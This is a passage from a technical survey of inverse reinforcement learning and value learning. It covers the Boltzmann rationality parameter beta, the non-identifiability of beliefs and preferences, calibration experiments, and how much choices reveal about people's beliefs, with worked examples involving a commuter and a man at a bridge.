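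Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't seem to help much. Counting the program's running time as well as its length doesn't change the indifferent pair's ranking, because that pair only has to run the policy once. Another suggestion is to require the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. That excludes the three pairs in the table, but a pair that combines the indifferent pair in some situations with the greedy pair in the rest could still meet the requirement.

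The argument so far shows only that the absurd pairs are about as simple as the simplest pair. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that they are also simpler than the sensible pair, which must be much longer because it has to specify people's biases in detail. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible planner would have to include that difference and countless others.

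This is the weakest part of the argument, and it is labelled a conjecture. A sensible pair of planner and goals contains information that the policy lacks, such as which purchases were mistakes, but an explanation can contain extra information and still be the shortest way to reproduce the facts. The laws of physics, for example, imply what would have happened if the world had started differently. No record of events contains that information, yet physicists expect the laws to be central to the shortest description of the record. If brains contain something like goals and something like a planner, the shortest program for a person's behaviour may contain them too. Each absurd pair would then be slightly longer than the sensible one. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so ten extra bits make it about a thousand times less likely. Nobody can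 check whether the conjecture is true, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general.

The answer hardly matters for the man at the bridge. The serious alternatives are that he gives himself a 0.5 chance and values the prize at 10, or that he gives himself a 0.25 chance and values it at 20. Neither is absurd, and both take about the same space to write down. If his real chance is 0.5, simplicity may slightly favour the first, because that number is already in a description of the world and can be reused for his belief. But this is a bias towards thinking that people are right, and it would apply just as strongly to someone who was wrong.

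### Assuming more about people

People constantly work out what others want and where they have gone wrong, and they often agree, as the onlookers did about the hungry student and the food trucks. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and say their result is no reason for despair. They conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and don't come from observing behaviour. They call these "normative assumptions" because they include ideas about what counts as reasonable. Examples might be that people rarely pursue what they hate, or that people who use a bridge have a fair idea of how safe it is.

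Assumptions like these can exclude the absurd pairs, but when several sensible explanations remain, the assumptions alone determine the answer. Suppose an analyst thinks that the man is nine times as likely to believe in a 0.5 chance as in a 0.25 chance, and that the prize is equally likely to be worth 10 or 20. After 100 walks with 73 crossings, the analyst can rule out two of the four combinations. A man with a 0.5 chance and a prize of 20 would almost always cross, and one with a 0.25 chance and a prize of 10 would cross only 18 percent of the time. The other two combinations both predict the observed 73 percent, so the odds between them are still nine to one. A second analyst who starts at even odds will end at even odds. Differences between priors usually shrink as data accumulate, but these two analysts would come no closer to agreeing however many more walks they watched.

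The source of the assumptions therefore matters a great deal, and shared intuition is not a very secure one. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known gambling puzzle, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one of the answers. An analyst would do better with data on how often people misjudge bridges, but those data would have to come from cases in which someone had already separated beliefs from preferences.

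### Looking beyond the policy

The other reply is to look for evidence outside the policy, most obviously by asking the man how safe he thinks the bridge is. But his answer is also behaviour, so a complete policy would include it, and a planner that makes him lie about bridges would fit that policy as well as one that makes him honest. Asking therefore works only if we assume some connection between what people say and what they think. That assumption is much weaker and more plausible than assuming that everyone's beliefs are accurate.

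Armstrong and Mindermann also consider how a person reaches a decision. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house, kings over tens. Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls his bet instead of folding. She may want the money and expect to win because she has worked out the odds from the cards. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and expect to lose because he seems so sure of himself. The second explanation reverses both her desire and her belief, so she calls in either case.

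If Alice were a computer program, someone could read her code to see why she acts as she does. One version of the program might estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if that chance is above one half, while another might estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it is below one half. The two versions do the same thing in this hand, but their code shows different reasons. In practice, one could also watch what Alice does when she knows Bob's cards, but interpreting that requires assuming that she acts sensibly on what she knows.

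Reading the code helps only if the variable called "chance of winning" really represents that, and a brain has no labelled variables. Researchers in the brain–machine interface study found a mistaken model in neural activity, but they had set the task and knew where the cursor was supposed to go. Someone observing Alice or the man at the bridge doesn't know the goal in advance.

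## Whether beta measures a person's rationality

When experimenters set the goal themselves, they can estimate β from how reliably people pursue it. If β were a trait, like eyesight, they could measure it once and use it to interpret the same person's behaviour when the goal is unknown. This might work if errors are just noise. But if many errors come from false beliefs, β will depend on how well the person understands the task, and a value estimated from one task may be misleading in another.

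### The scale problem

β means nothing until someone fixes the units of reward. The log-odds reveal only β times the gap between two Q-values, so if all the commuter's rewards double and β halves, her choices stay the same. The same is true with soft Q-values, because the factor 1/β in front of the log-sum-exp doubles along with the rewards. Her record fits someone who cares a lot about the difference and chooses carelessly, and it fits someone who cares half as much and has twice the β.

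Pitis points out that no set of axioms determines β, and calls any claim about the right temperature "vacuous" unless the reward scale is fixed. In practice, this means RLHF depends only on the ratio between the scale of the learned reward and the size of the penalty for moving away from the original model, so developers who tune both could tune just one.

An analyst can fix the units by convention, for instance by scaling every candidate reward function to the same overall size. β is then identifiable, but someone with strong preferences will seem more rational than someone with weak ones. Alternatively, the analyst can estimate β from a task with known rewards, such as points in a game. That β is measured per point, so applying it to the commuter's choice of trains requires knowing how many points an early arrival is worth to her.

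A ratio of two betas is safer to interpret than a single beta. If someone both demonstrates a task and compares finished attempts at it, with the same unknown rewards in mind, the unknown scale of those rewards cancels in the ratio. The analyst can then say, for example, that the person is three times as reliable at comparing as at demonstrating, but not how reliable they are at either.

### Calibrating beta on known rewards

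*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) tested whether measuring β is worth the effort. Earlier work had mostly set β to 1 or another fixed value, regardless of the kind of feedback people gave.

The simulated people moved around a 10 × 10 grid of coloured tiles. A reward function assigned a value to each of four colours, and the squares of the four values always added up to 1, which fixed the scale of the rewards. The simulated people gave feedback by demonstrating a route, comparing two routes, or choosing when to stop a robot on its way.

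In the calibration phase, the person responded five times to each of four known reward functions. The analyst then chose the β that made these 20 responses most likely. For comparisons and stops, this means maximising

Σ_i [ β r(c_i) − log Σ_c exp(β r(c)) ]

where c_i is the person's i-th choice and the inner sum runs over the options they had. Setting the derivative to zero gives a simple condition: the model must earn the same average reward as the person did. A calibrated β is therefore the person's average score on the calibration tasks, expressed in different units. Nothing in the calculation depends on why they lost points.

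Next, the person gave five responses to a new reward function, which the robot had to infer. Ghosal and colleagues compared a robot that used the fitted β with one that assumed a default β of 1 and an "oracle" that knew the true β. They scored each version by its regret, which is 0 if acting on the inferred reward is as good as acting on the true one, and 1 if it is no better than acting at random. When responses were very noisy, the fitted version did much better than the default and about as well as the oracle. Twenty responses were enough to estimate β with an average error of 0.05 to 0.06.

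### Why overestimating beta does more harm

The default version did badly when the true β was below 1, but setting the default too low hurt performance only slightly. Ghosal and colleagues explain this asymmetry with three propositions, relying mainly on two of them.

A higher assumed β makes the robot more confident. At β = 0, it learns nothing and keeps its prior. As β grows, it eventually rules out every reward function on which the person's choice wasn't the best available. A higher assumed β also makes each mistake count more against the true reward function. If a choice falls short of the best option by Δ, its probability under that function is at most exp(−βΔ), which shrinks exponentially as β rises.

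The remaining proposition is that if a person never makes mistakes, the true reward function is a best fit at any β. The proof leaves out the softmax denominator, which differs between reward functions, and the proposition isn't true in general. If the commuter always takes the fast train, a gap of 2 fits her choices better than a gap of 1, even if the true gap is 1. But it's enough that the true reward function never fits an error-free record worse than random guessing does, which holds because the best of n options always has a probability of at least 1/n.

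The commuter's true gap and true β are both 1, so she takes the fast train on 73 of 100 mornings. Suppose an analyst is comparing these true values with the hypothesis that she is indifferent between the trains. Each morning's choice multiplies the odds in favour of the true values by some factor.

| Assumed β | Factor for a fast train | Factor for a direct train | Odds after 100 mornings |
|---|---|---|---|
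| 0.2 | 1.10 | 0.90 | 60 to 1 for the truth |
| 1 | 1.46 | 0.54 | 59,000 to 1 for the truth |
| 5 | 1.99 | 0.013 | More than 10²⁸ to 1 against it |

A good choice of beta can at most double the odds, but the damage from a bad choice has no limit. An analyst who guesses too low reaches the right answer with less confidence than the data warrant, while one who guesses too high is certain of the wrong answer.

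An analyst who could consider any gap would infer a gap of 0.2 and get only the units wrong. In the grid experiments, all the reward functions were the same size, so a robot that expected too few mistakes couldn't attribute the extra ones to mild preferences. It had to change the relative values of the colours instead.

Ghosal and colleagues confirmed the asymmetry by changing the default β for short-sighted simulated people. Lowering it to 0.5 narrowed the gap between the default and fitted versions, and raising it to 5 widened the gap. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a newer Bayesian method. Its experiments tested four assumed values of β on each of four kinds of simulated expert, from random to optimal, and slightly underestimating β seemed better than overestimating it.

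In the grid experiments, guessing a low beta made the inferred values of the colours less accurate, even though the resulting behaviour was about as good. A low guess can also lead a robot to ask the wrong questions.

### Which feedback is most informative

A demonstration is a choice among all possible routes, so it can reveal more than a comparison between two, but Ghosal and colleagues found that this depends on β. Demonstrations were the most informative feedback from reliable people, while comparisons were better from unreliable people, even when the person had the same β for both types of feedback. Jeon and colleagues had found that demonstrations were the most useful feedback at first and comparisons became useful later, but their simulated person was perfectly rational.

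They explain this with a small artificial example. Some options are very good or very bad depending on what the person wants, so choosing one reveals a lot. Many more are only mildly good or bad, and choosing one of these reveals little. A noisy demonstrator will often land on an uninformative option because there are so many of them. A comparison can avoid this by offering only two revealing options, but it may be about something the person doesn't care about, and then the answer reveals nothing. In their example, comparisons were more informative below a β of about 1, and demonstrations were more informative above it.

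β therefore affects both which question a robot should ask and how it should interpret the answer. Ghosal and colleagues separated these effects by giving the robot the correct β for one purpose and a default for the other. When the true values were 0.1 for demonstrations, 1 for stops and 10 for comparisons, and the default was 1, it mattered most to have the right β when choosing the question. A robot that didn't know how good the person was at comparisons asked for too few of them. When the default was 10 and every true value was 1 or less, with demonstrations the most reliable, interpretation mattered more.

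### Seven people with two betas each

The user study had seven participants, aged 21 to 58. Each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions, which they could see on the screen. Comparisons were easy because participants had unlimited time and could see how many steps each route spent on each colour. Demonstrations were hard because the game ran at six steps a second, and the marker kept sliding in the same direction if a player didn't press a key in time.

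Ghosal and colleagues fitted β to each person's responses on four reward functions and then tried to infer the fifth. Repeating this for each of the five functions and seven participants gave 35 trials. Fitting β significantly improved inference from demonstrations compared with assuming a β of 1 (p = 0.02), but not from comparisons (p = 0.34), where participants were already close to optimal. The improvement was clearest when the robot could choose which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001). The sample was small, and the results aren't fully independent because each person contributed five trials.

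The study is good evidence for calibration and fairly good evidence against treating β as a trait. The same people, with the same reward functions in front of them, were nearly perfect at one task and unreliable at the other, which used a different interface. A β for their demonstrations measures how well they cope with a sliding marker at six steps a second, and would presumably rise if the game ran at half the speed.

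### Differences between people and between situations

Even within one task, some people are better than others. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, estimated each demonstrator's skill without knowing the reward or having any skill ratings, using only the record of who gave which demonstration. In their model for discrete choices, a demonstrator follows the best policy with probability ρ and otherwise picks an action uniformly at random. Unlike a softmax β, ρ doesn't make disastrous mistakes less likely than harmless ones. The method learns the best policy and everyone's skill together.

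In one test, six people gave 300 demonstrations in total of a robot arm placing a square nut on a rod. Beliaev and colleagues trained on seven subsets of the demonstrations. On average, the learned policy succeeded 66.4 percent of the time, compared with 61.6 percent for a strong method that ignored who gave each demonstration. With all 300 demonstrations, both succeeded 78 percent of the time. In another test, they divided online chess players into five groups by rating and estimated each group's skill from endgames with only kings and pawns. The estimates rose with each higher-rated group, but only from 0.921 to 0.933.

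The method can also let skill vary with the situation. This helped in a simulation with three tasks in a row and three demonstrators, each an expert at one task and almost random at the other two. The learned policy combined their strengths and scored 0.70, compared with 0.44 for the best demonstrator. Letting skill vary did not improve results in the other experiments, including the two that used human data.

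A problem similar to the scale problem arises here. A policy that mixes good and bad actions may be the best policy carried out perfectly, or a sharper policy carried out by less skilled people. Beliaev and colleagues prove that the right answer can be unique only if the analyst already knows which skills each situation requires and the situations overlap enough in those skills.

*Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) makes the same change to softmax, replacing the constant β with a function β(s) of the state. A driver, for example, might be reliable on a motorway and erratic at a roundabout. The cost of a route is then the sum, over its states, of β(s) times the state's cost. Both β(s) and the state's cost are weighted sums of the state's features, so swapping the two sets of weights leaves every prediction unchanged. An analyst therefore can't tell from one person's behaviour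 which set describes what the person wants and which describes where they are reliable.

Lerner proposes observing several people who want the same thing and taking the weights they share as the reward. This works if they struggle in different places, but if everyone misreads the same road sign, the method would treat their shared confusion as part of the reward. The method recovered the weights of simulated agents in a preliminary test on a grid, but Lerner did not run the planned experiments with human data, so the idea remains mostly untested.

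*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) takes this further and gives each human judgement its own β, according to how reliable that judgement is likely to be. A reward model then learns less from the judgements that bias has probably distorted. Used this way, β is more a weight on a piece of evidence than a measure of the person who supplied it.

### Planning effort

The softmax formula makes the probability of an action depend on its value, but not on how hard that value is to work out. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) describes an agent that prefers an orange star to a blue one and goes to it when the route is easy to find. In a maze where finding the route takes more searching, the agent goes to the blue star instead, even though the route to the orange star is not any longer. The values are the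 same in both mazes, so no β can explain the change.

Their alternative replaces β with a budget, which is how long the agent thinks before acting. They assume that the agent improves its plan step by step and can stop at any time. Computing what the agent would do after 20 steps of thought also gives what it would do after one, two or ten, so it takes little extra computation to compare all the budgets and see which best explains the behaviour.

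In the first test, simulated agents looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 moves ahead in a maze with five exits of different values. The budget model predicted their next move correctly 44 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for softmax with a fitted β. It also recovered the agents' budgets almost perfectly. The budget model had an advantage, since Jacob and colleagues had used it to generate the data. The fitted β did not differ significantly between the agents, so it couldn't distinguish one that planned 20 moves ahead from one that planned a single move.

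The two approaches predicted real people's behaviour almost equally well. In one game, a speaker describes one of three colours and a listener has to pick it out. When Jacob and colleagues grouped players by skill, the budget model identified the intended colour 84.0 percent of the time and the softmax model 83.9 percent. When they grouped rounds by difficulty, the softmax model did slightly better, at 83.5 percent to the budget model's 82.7 percent. In chess, the budget model predicted 44.2 percent of moves and the model it was compared with predicted 43.8 percent, but that model varied a setting of the search procedure instead of a softmax β.

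The budgets were more interpretable than predictive. In chess, they rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed per move. So the estimated budget measures something real about thinking, but it isn't a fixed property of the player, because the same person has a smaller budget in a blitz game.

### Errors that repeat

Softmax also assumes that choices are independent, so once the rewards and β are known, what someone did yesterday doesn't help predict what they will do today. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of someone who can walk to work by three routes with rewards of 4, 5 and 1. At β = 1, softmax gives the best route a probability of 72 percent. That prediction stays the same even after the person has taken the second-best route four days in a row, which had a probability of about 1 in 200 under the model.

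Laidlaw and Dragan apply the exponential to whole policies instead of single choices:

p(π) ∝ exp(β J(π))

where J(π) is the total reward that policy π earns on average. The person draws a policy once and then sticks to it. An observer starts with this distribution as a prior and updates it with each action. After four days on the second-best route, their model predicts that the person will take it again with a probability of 73 percent.

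Tests of the idea used recordings of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. The games lasted about three minutes and took place in three different kitchens. Each model predicted a player's next action from the actions so far. Ordinary softmax did no better than random guessing in any of the kitchens. The policy version did nearly as well as a model trained on recordings of other people in the same kitchen, although it had seen no human data before the game began.

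Two details weaken the evidence against softmax. Most of the recorded actions were "stay", which does nothing, and softmax predicted too few of them. When Laidlaw and Dragan left these actions out, softmax improved but still came last of the three. They also set β to 10 for both models instead of fitting it to the players. This was the lowest value at which a simulated player still earned a worthwhile reward. With a fitted β, softmax could have done at least as well as random guessing, because β = 0 is random guessing. But no β would have let softmax learn from a player's earlier mistakes.

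Repetition also affects how much evidence a record of choices provides. A hundred mornings of a walker's routes are a hundred pieces of evidence about what they like if they choose afresh each morning, but little more than one if they settled on a route in their first week and never reconsidered it. An analyst who mistakes the second case for the first will become far too confident that the usual route is the favourite. Laidlaw and Dragan mention biases, muscle memory and limited computing power as possible reasons people repeat themselves, but don't settle on an explanation. A false belief would also lead to repetition.

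### How a false belief passes for a low beta

Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people with systematic biases, who all chose with a β of 1 relative to their own biased valuations. Short-sighted people discounted the future too heavily, and others paid too much attention to the most intense moments of a route. In both cases, fitting β improved inference, though often not to the level of an oracle that was given the bias. With both biases at once, regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with the fitted one and 0.05 for the oracle. In these simulations, β compensated well for errors that were systematic rather than random.

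It failed for optimism, the one bias in this part of the study that is a false belief about dynamics. Optimists believed that good outcomes were more likely than they really were:

P_believed(s′ | s, a) ∝ P_real(s′ | s, a) exp(τ [ r(s, a) + γ V(s′) ])

The person is optimistic when τ is positive and pessimistic when it is negative. The fitted β did no better than the default, and both did worse as τ moved away from 0. At extreme values of τ, softmax did not come close to reproducing the behaviour with any reward function. The fitted β also varied more between reward functions than it did for short-sighted people. This makes sense because a false belief does a lot of harm when it concerns something the person wants and none when it doesn't.

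Suppose a traveller regularly makes four journeys, each with two options, one worth 1 more than the other. Her β is 3, so she picks the better option 95 percent of the time when she knows the facts. On the fourth journey, she believes the worse option is worth 1 more than the better one. She therefore picks the worse option 27 percent of the time across all four journeys, and an analyst who pools her choices will estimate her β at 0.98. The table compares her with a traveller who has that β and no false beliefs.

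| Share of worse choices | First three journeys | Fourth journey | All four | All four, with doubled rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy traveller, β = 0.98 | 27% | 27% | 27% | 12% |
| Misinformed traveller, β = 3 | 5% | 95% | 27% | 25% |

The two travellers have the same overall error rate, but the misinformed one makes nearly all her errors on the fourth journey, where she is wrong far more than half the time. Softmax noise can't produce such a high error rate at any positive β. Doubling the rewards makes the noisy traveller less likely to choose wrongly, but it makes the misinformed one even more likely to take the wrong option on the fourth journey. Her re-estimated β is then 0.55 instead of 0.98, a change that wouldn't occur if β were a trait.

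Raising the stakes can also distinguish a false belief from a habit, which repetition alone can't do. The commuter whose habit alone would put her on the direct train 80 percent of mornings took the more valuable fast train 40 percent of the time at β = 1. If the rewards doubled, she would take it 65 percent of the time, because she would gain more by overriding the habit. Someone who falsely believed the direct train was better would not take the fast train more often, because she would not expect to gain from it.

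If experience corrects a person's beliefs, changes in their choices over time can also help show whether their mistakes come from wrong beliefs or from β. Abdel Sadek and colleagues model a softmax chooser who is still learning what the options are worth. At time t, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β R̂_t(a)), where R̂_t is the person's current estimate of the reward. They assume that the total error in these estimates grows more slowly than time, so the average error shrinks towards zero. Mistakes caused by wrong estimates then fade, leaving those that come from β. An analyst who fitted one β to each month's choices would see it rise as the person learned.

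All of these tests need known rewards. Without them, the analyst could say that the traveller prefers the other option on the fourth journey. A stable β also doesn't prove the model is right. For the most short-sighted people in Ghosal and colleagues' simulations, the fitted β hardly varied between reward functions and softmax matched the behaviour closely, but the inferred rewards were still worse than the oracle's. Many different reward functions fitted about equally well.

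Differences between kinds of feedback are also suggestive. A false belief about how the controls work makes a person's demonstration worse, but it doesn't affect their comparison of two finished routes, because they don't have to predict what will happen. The participants in the user study showed this pattern, though slowness at the controls would also produce it.

### Assuming that people are more rational than they are

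If overestimating β is the worse mistake, it matters whether an observer is more likely to overestimate or underestimate it. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) examined this for language models in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*. They started with a dataset of more than 13,000 choices between gambles, such as a certain $5 or an even chance of $10, each answered by at least 15 people. From these they selected 9,831 problems that stated the odds and showed participants the results of their choices.

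They asked several models, all released by mid-2024 and now well out of date, to predict what a participant would choose. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the option of higher expected value, compared with only 0.48 for people's actual choices. The more capable models generally predicted more rational choices, with correlations of 0.57 for the smaller Llama 3 model and 0.80 for the larger one. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models' predictions were less rational but mostly matched people's choices no better, and GPT-4-Turbo's sometimes seemed not to depend on the probabilities at all.

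The 0.48 figure doesn't translate into a β. Even perfect softmax choosers would fall short of 1, because they would split almost evenly between options of nearly equal value. People also depart from expected value in regular ways, for instance by taking risks when the chance of a gain is small and avoiding them when it is large. Liu and colleagues note that earlier work had captured the choices in this dataset with fairly simple machine learning models, so much of what a single β would treat as noise is predictable.

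People also overestimate how rational others are. In a second experiment, the models inferred what a person liked from the set of objects that person had chosen. GPT-4o's inferences correlated at 0.97 with those of human participants, and both were close to those of a rational choice model. Agreement with human judges is therefore a poor test of whether a model accounts for human error. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys instead of people, its predictions were less rational and closer to people's actual choices.

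## How much choices reveal about beliefs when the goal is known

The Lunar Lander players were trying to land between two flags, so Reddy and colleagues could hold the reward fixed and fit only the players' beliefs. When an analyst knows exactly what a person wants, the person's choices are evidence about their believed dynamics alone. The amount of evidence depends on how noisily the person chooses, and it isn't greatest when they choose without noise.

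### Three bits from a perfect planner

A man moves between three rooms by pressing one of two unlabelled buttons, and he wants to spend as much time as possible in the third room. In each room, each button has some probability of sending him to each of the three rooms. As in the earlier problem with three states and two actions, this leaves 12 free numbers. The man knows all 12 and always presses the best button. An observer knows the man's goal but not the probabilities, and treats every possible set of 12 numbers as equally likely.

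Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, worked out how much this observer learns from seeing the man's policy. With n states and m actions, the observer learns exactly n log₂ m bits, where one bit is enough information to halve the possibilities. For the man, with three states and two actions, this is 3 log₂ 2 = 3 bits.

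There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 policies, one for each way of assigning a button to every room. The first of the proof's two main steps shows that each policy is best in an equal share of the possible worlds. If the best policy in a world is to press left in every room, then swapping what the two buttons do in the second room makes the best policy left, right, left. This swap pairs off the worlds where the first policy is best with those where the second is best. It only reorders the 12 numbers, so the two sets of worlds fill regions of equal volume. Similar swaps link all eight policies, so all eight regions have the same volume.

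The second step shows that ties are negligible. The difference in value between two policies is a real analytic function of the transition probabilities, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. It isn't zero everywhere, because in a room where the two policies differ, one button could lead straight to the third room while everything else is random, and then the policy that uses that button does better. So almost every world has a single best policy. The eight regions therefore divide the space into equal parts, and seeing the policy tells the observer which region the world is in. In general there are mⁿ policies, so seeing the policy gives log mⁿ = n log m bits.

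The result doesn't depend on the discount factor or on which rooms the man likes, as long as he doesn't like them all equally. It also holds if he maximizes his long-run average reward or, with a small qualification, his total reward over a fixed number of steps. It holds because an optimal policy must give the right action in every state, and picking out the right action from m takes log m bits.

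From these three bits, the observer can learn which button is better in each room, but not how reliable either button is. Watching the man for longer won't reveal anything more, because he will press the same buttons every time.

With other priors the observer may learn even less. Harwood and colleagues prove that an observer can expect to learn at most n log m under any prior, and exactly that much under any prior that treats the actions alike. The analyst's prior doesn't treat the commuter's trains alike, because the analyst already knows what the direct train does. If q is the probability the commuter gives to the connection waiting, the fast train has a Q-value of 0.5 × 5q = 2.5q and the direct train has a Q-value of 1. A perfect chooser therefore takes the fast train if q is above 0.4. If every q is equally likely beforehand, the analyst can expect to learn 0.97 bits from the choice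 instead of one.

The theorem also requires that rewards depend only on states. If someone hates buses so much that they would never take one, whatever they believed about the timetable, we can't infer anything about their beliefs from the fact that they don't take the bus.

### From the real world to the believed one

The man in the three rooms knows how the buttons work, but an analyst can't assume this about people. The proof only requires that his policy be the best one for a particular set of transition probabilities, which don't have to be the real ones. If he is wrong about the buttons but plans perfectly from what he believes, his policy is the best one for his believed dynamics, so the observer learns three bits about his beliefs and nothing directly about the buttons.

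The prior changes to describe the observer's uncertainty about the man's beliefs. A uniform prior is less natural here because people usually have some idea of how things work. Suppose the observer is 90 percent sure, separately for each room, which button the man thinks is better. Each room then provides 0.47 bits on average, and the whole policy provides 1.4 bits. Behaviour reveals the most about a person's beliefs when it looks like a mistake. If the man presses the unexpected button in one room, that press alone provides 3.3 bits.

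This makes it hard to check the assumption that people plan well. Someone who plans perfectly but has a false belief about the buttons may rarely reach the third room, so their results don't show whether they plan well.

### What noise adds

Harwood and colleagues leave noisy choosers to later work. A softmax chooser's log-odds, divided by β, give the size of the gap between two Q-values as well as which is larger. The misinformed commuter has a β of 3 and takes the fast train on 18 percent of mornings, so her log-odds are about −1.5 and the gap is −0.5. Solving 2.5q − 1 = −0.5 gives q = 0.2. If she always chose the train with the higher Q-value, the analyst would know only that q was below 0.4.

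Even an exact softmax policy doesn't always determine what someone believes. For the man in the three rooms, it gives three equations for 12 unknown probabilities. The same problem can arise with a single choice. Suppose the man at the bridge values the prize at 10 and the bridge at 5, and might also arrive with wet feet and a damaged prize worth 5. He may think he has a 50 percent chance of crossing safely and no chance of getting wet, or a 25 percent chance of crossing safely and a 50 percent chance of getting wet, since both beliefs make the bridge worth 5.

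Nobody observes exact choice probabilities either. A choice among m options carries at most log₂ m bits, and a noisy one usually carries far less. If the commuter has a β of 1 and every q is equally likely beforehand, the analyst learns only about 0.08 bits from her first morning, compared with 0.97 bits if she were a perfect chooser. But a perfect chooser's second morning would add nothing, while the noisy commuter's choices keep adding information and after about 30 mornings have revealed more in total than a perfect chooser's would.

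### How much noise is best

To see how the information in each choice depends on β, let Δ be the gap between the Q-values of two options and p the probability of taking the better one:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ))

The standard measure of what one observation says about an unknown number is its Fisher information. Take the logarithm of the probability of what the person did, and find its slope as Δ changes. The slope is β(1 − p) if they took the better option and −βp if they took the worse one. Fisher information is the average of the squared slope:

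I(Δ) = p β²(1 − p)² + (1 − p) β²p² = β² p(1 − p)

After N independent choices, the analyst's estimate of the gap has a standard error of about 1/√(N × I). If the commuter correctly believes that the connection waits on 80 percent of mornings, her gap is 1. The table assumes that the analyst knows her β.

| β | Takes the better train | Information per choice | Mornings needed to estimate her belief with a standard error of 4 percentage points |
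|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.06 | 1,700 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 510 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.42 | 240 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.17 | 600 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.005 | 22,000 |

Her choices reveal most about the gap when they are moderately noisy. At a low β they hardly depend on the gap, and at a high β she almost always takes the better train, whether the gap is 1 or 2. With a β of 10 and a gap of 1, she takes the worse train about once in 22,000 mornings, so the analyst would need a very long record to learn how much worse she thinks it is. Her choices are most informative when β times the gap is about 2.4, where she takes the better train 92 percent of the time.

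The most informative level of noise therefore depends on the size of the gap. If the gap were 0.1, a β of 10 would give the most information of any value in the table, about 20 per choice. Reliable people's choices reveal much more when the decision is close than when it is easy.

### When irrationality helps

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) show something similar in *Human irrationality* for the reverse problem, where the observer knows the dynamics and wants to infer the reward. They prove that in some problems a perfectly rational person's policy carries no information about the reward, while a softmax-rational person's policy identifies it completely.

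The same argument works for beliefs. Suppose the man at the bridge values the prize at 20 and the road at 4, and the observer thinks he is equally likely to put his chance of crossing at 25, 30, 35 or 40 percent. The bridge is then worth 5, 6, 7 or 8 to him, so a perfect chooser always crosses and the observer learns nothing about his belief. At β = 1 he would cross 73, 88, 95 or 98 percent of the time. The observer could identify his belief from these frequencies, gaining two bits of information, though it could take many walks to tell 95 percent from 98.

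Chan and colleagues also simulated eight kinds of irrationality by changing one part of the Bellman equation at a time. They used 20 random decision problems with ten states, two actions and 64 possible reward functions, and gave the observer the exact model of each person's irrationality. For seven of the eight kinds, the observer learned more about the reward than from a rational person in at least one setting. The exception was a distorted sense of gains and losses. With 30 observed steps, softmax choices were most informative at β = 10, but the observer learned even more from two kinds of false belief. Optimism was the most informative, followed by treating all the possible outcomes of an action as almost equally likely.

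A bias helps an observer infer what people want when it makes people who want different things behave differently. In some positions on a small grid of slippery ice, a rational person stepped away from a hole whichever of two rewards was larger, while an optimist took the risk and headed for the larger one. In a driving simulation with four possible reward functions, drivers who planned seven steps ahead always merged between two other cars, so their behaviour revealed almost nothing about their reward function. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, so their behaviour gave the observer about one of the two bits needed to identify the reward function.

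These benefits depend on knowing how the person is irrational. When the observer treated biased people as softmax choosers with a β of 10, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its prior. Optimism was the most informative bias when the observer modelled it correctly, but Ghosal and colleagues, who used the same formula for optimism, found that a fitted β didn't help. An observer that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength often still did better than one that assumed softmax. All of these people were simulated, so the results show how much a good model of human error would help, but not whether anyone has such a model.

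### Finding the point where a person switches

Choices reveal most about a person's beliefs when the options seem almost equally good. An experimenter who can adjust the stakes doesn't have to rely on noise in the person's choices, because they can change the stakes until the person switches from one option to the other.

Suppose the man at the bridge always takes the better option, values the prize at 10 and the road at 4, and currently takes the road. The experimenter tells him that, with probability α, workers have replaced the bridge with one that never fails. If he believes the old bridge will hold with probability q, crossing is worth 10 × [α + (1 − α)q] to him, and he starts to cross when this reaches 4. If he switches at α = 0.2, then 0.2 + 0.8q = 0.4, so q is 0.25. Without the announcement, his choice of the road would show only that q is below 0.4.

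Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, generalise this method in a theorem. Suppose an observer knows an agent's utility function and sees its best response to every mixture of simple changes to the environment. In almost all cases, the mixtures at which the best response switches determine everything that affects the agent's utility, including which variables cause which others and with what probabilities. If the agent falls slightly short of the best response, the errors in the recovered model grow in proportion to the shortfall.

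The theorem requires that the best decision depends on the environment, and that the decision doesn't change what determines the payoff. The bridge example meets the second condition, because the bridge is equally sound whether or not the man crosses. Most sequences of decisions violate that condition, because an early choice determines which situation the person faces next.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, deal with sequences by giving the agent a choice between two goals. The commuter, for example, could bet on how many times the connection will wait over the next ten mornings she takes the fast train, choosing either "at most r" or "more than r". The prize is the same either way, so she should pick the side she thinks more likely. If she believes the connection waits 80 percent of the time, she gives "more than 7" a 68 percent chance and "more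 than 8" a 38 percent chance. She therefore bets on "more than r" up to r = 7 and switches to "at most r" at r = 8.

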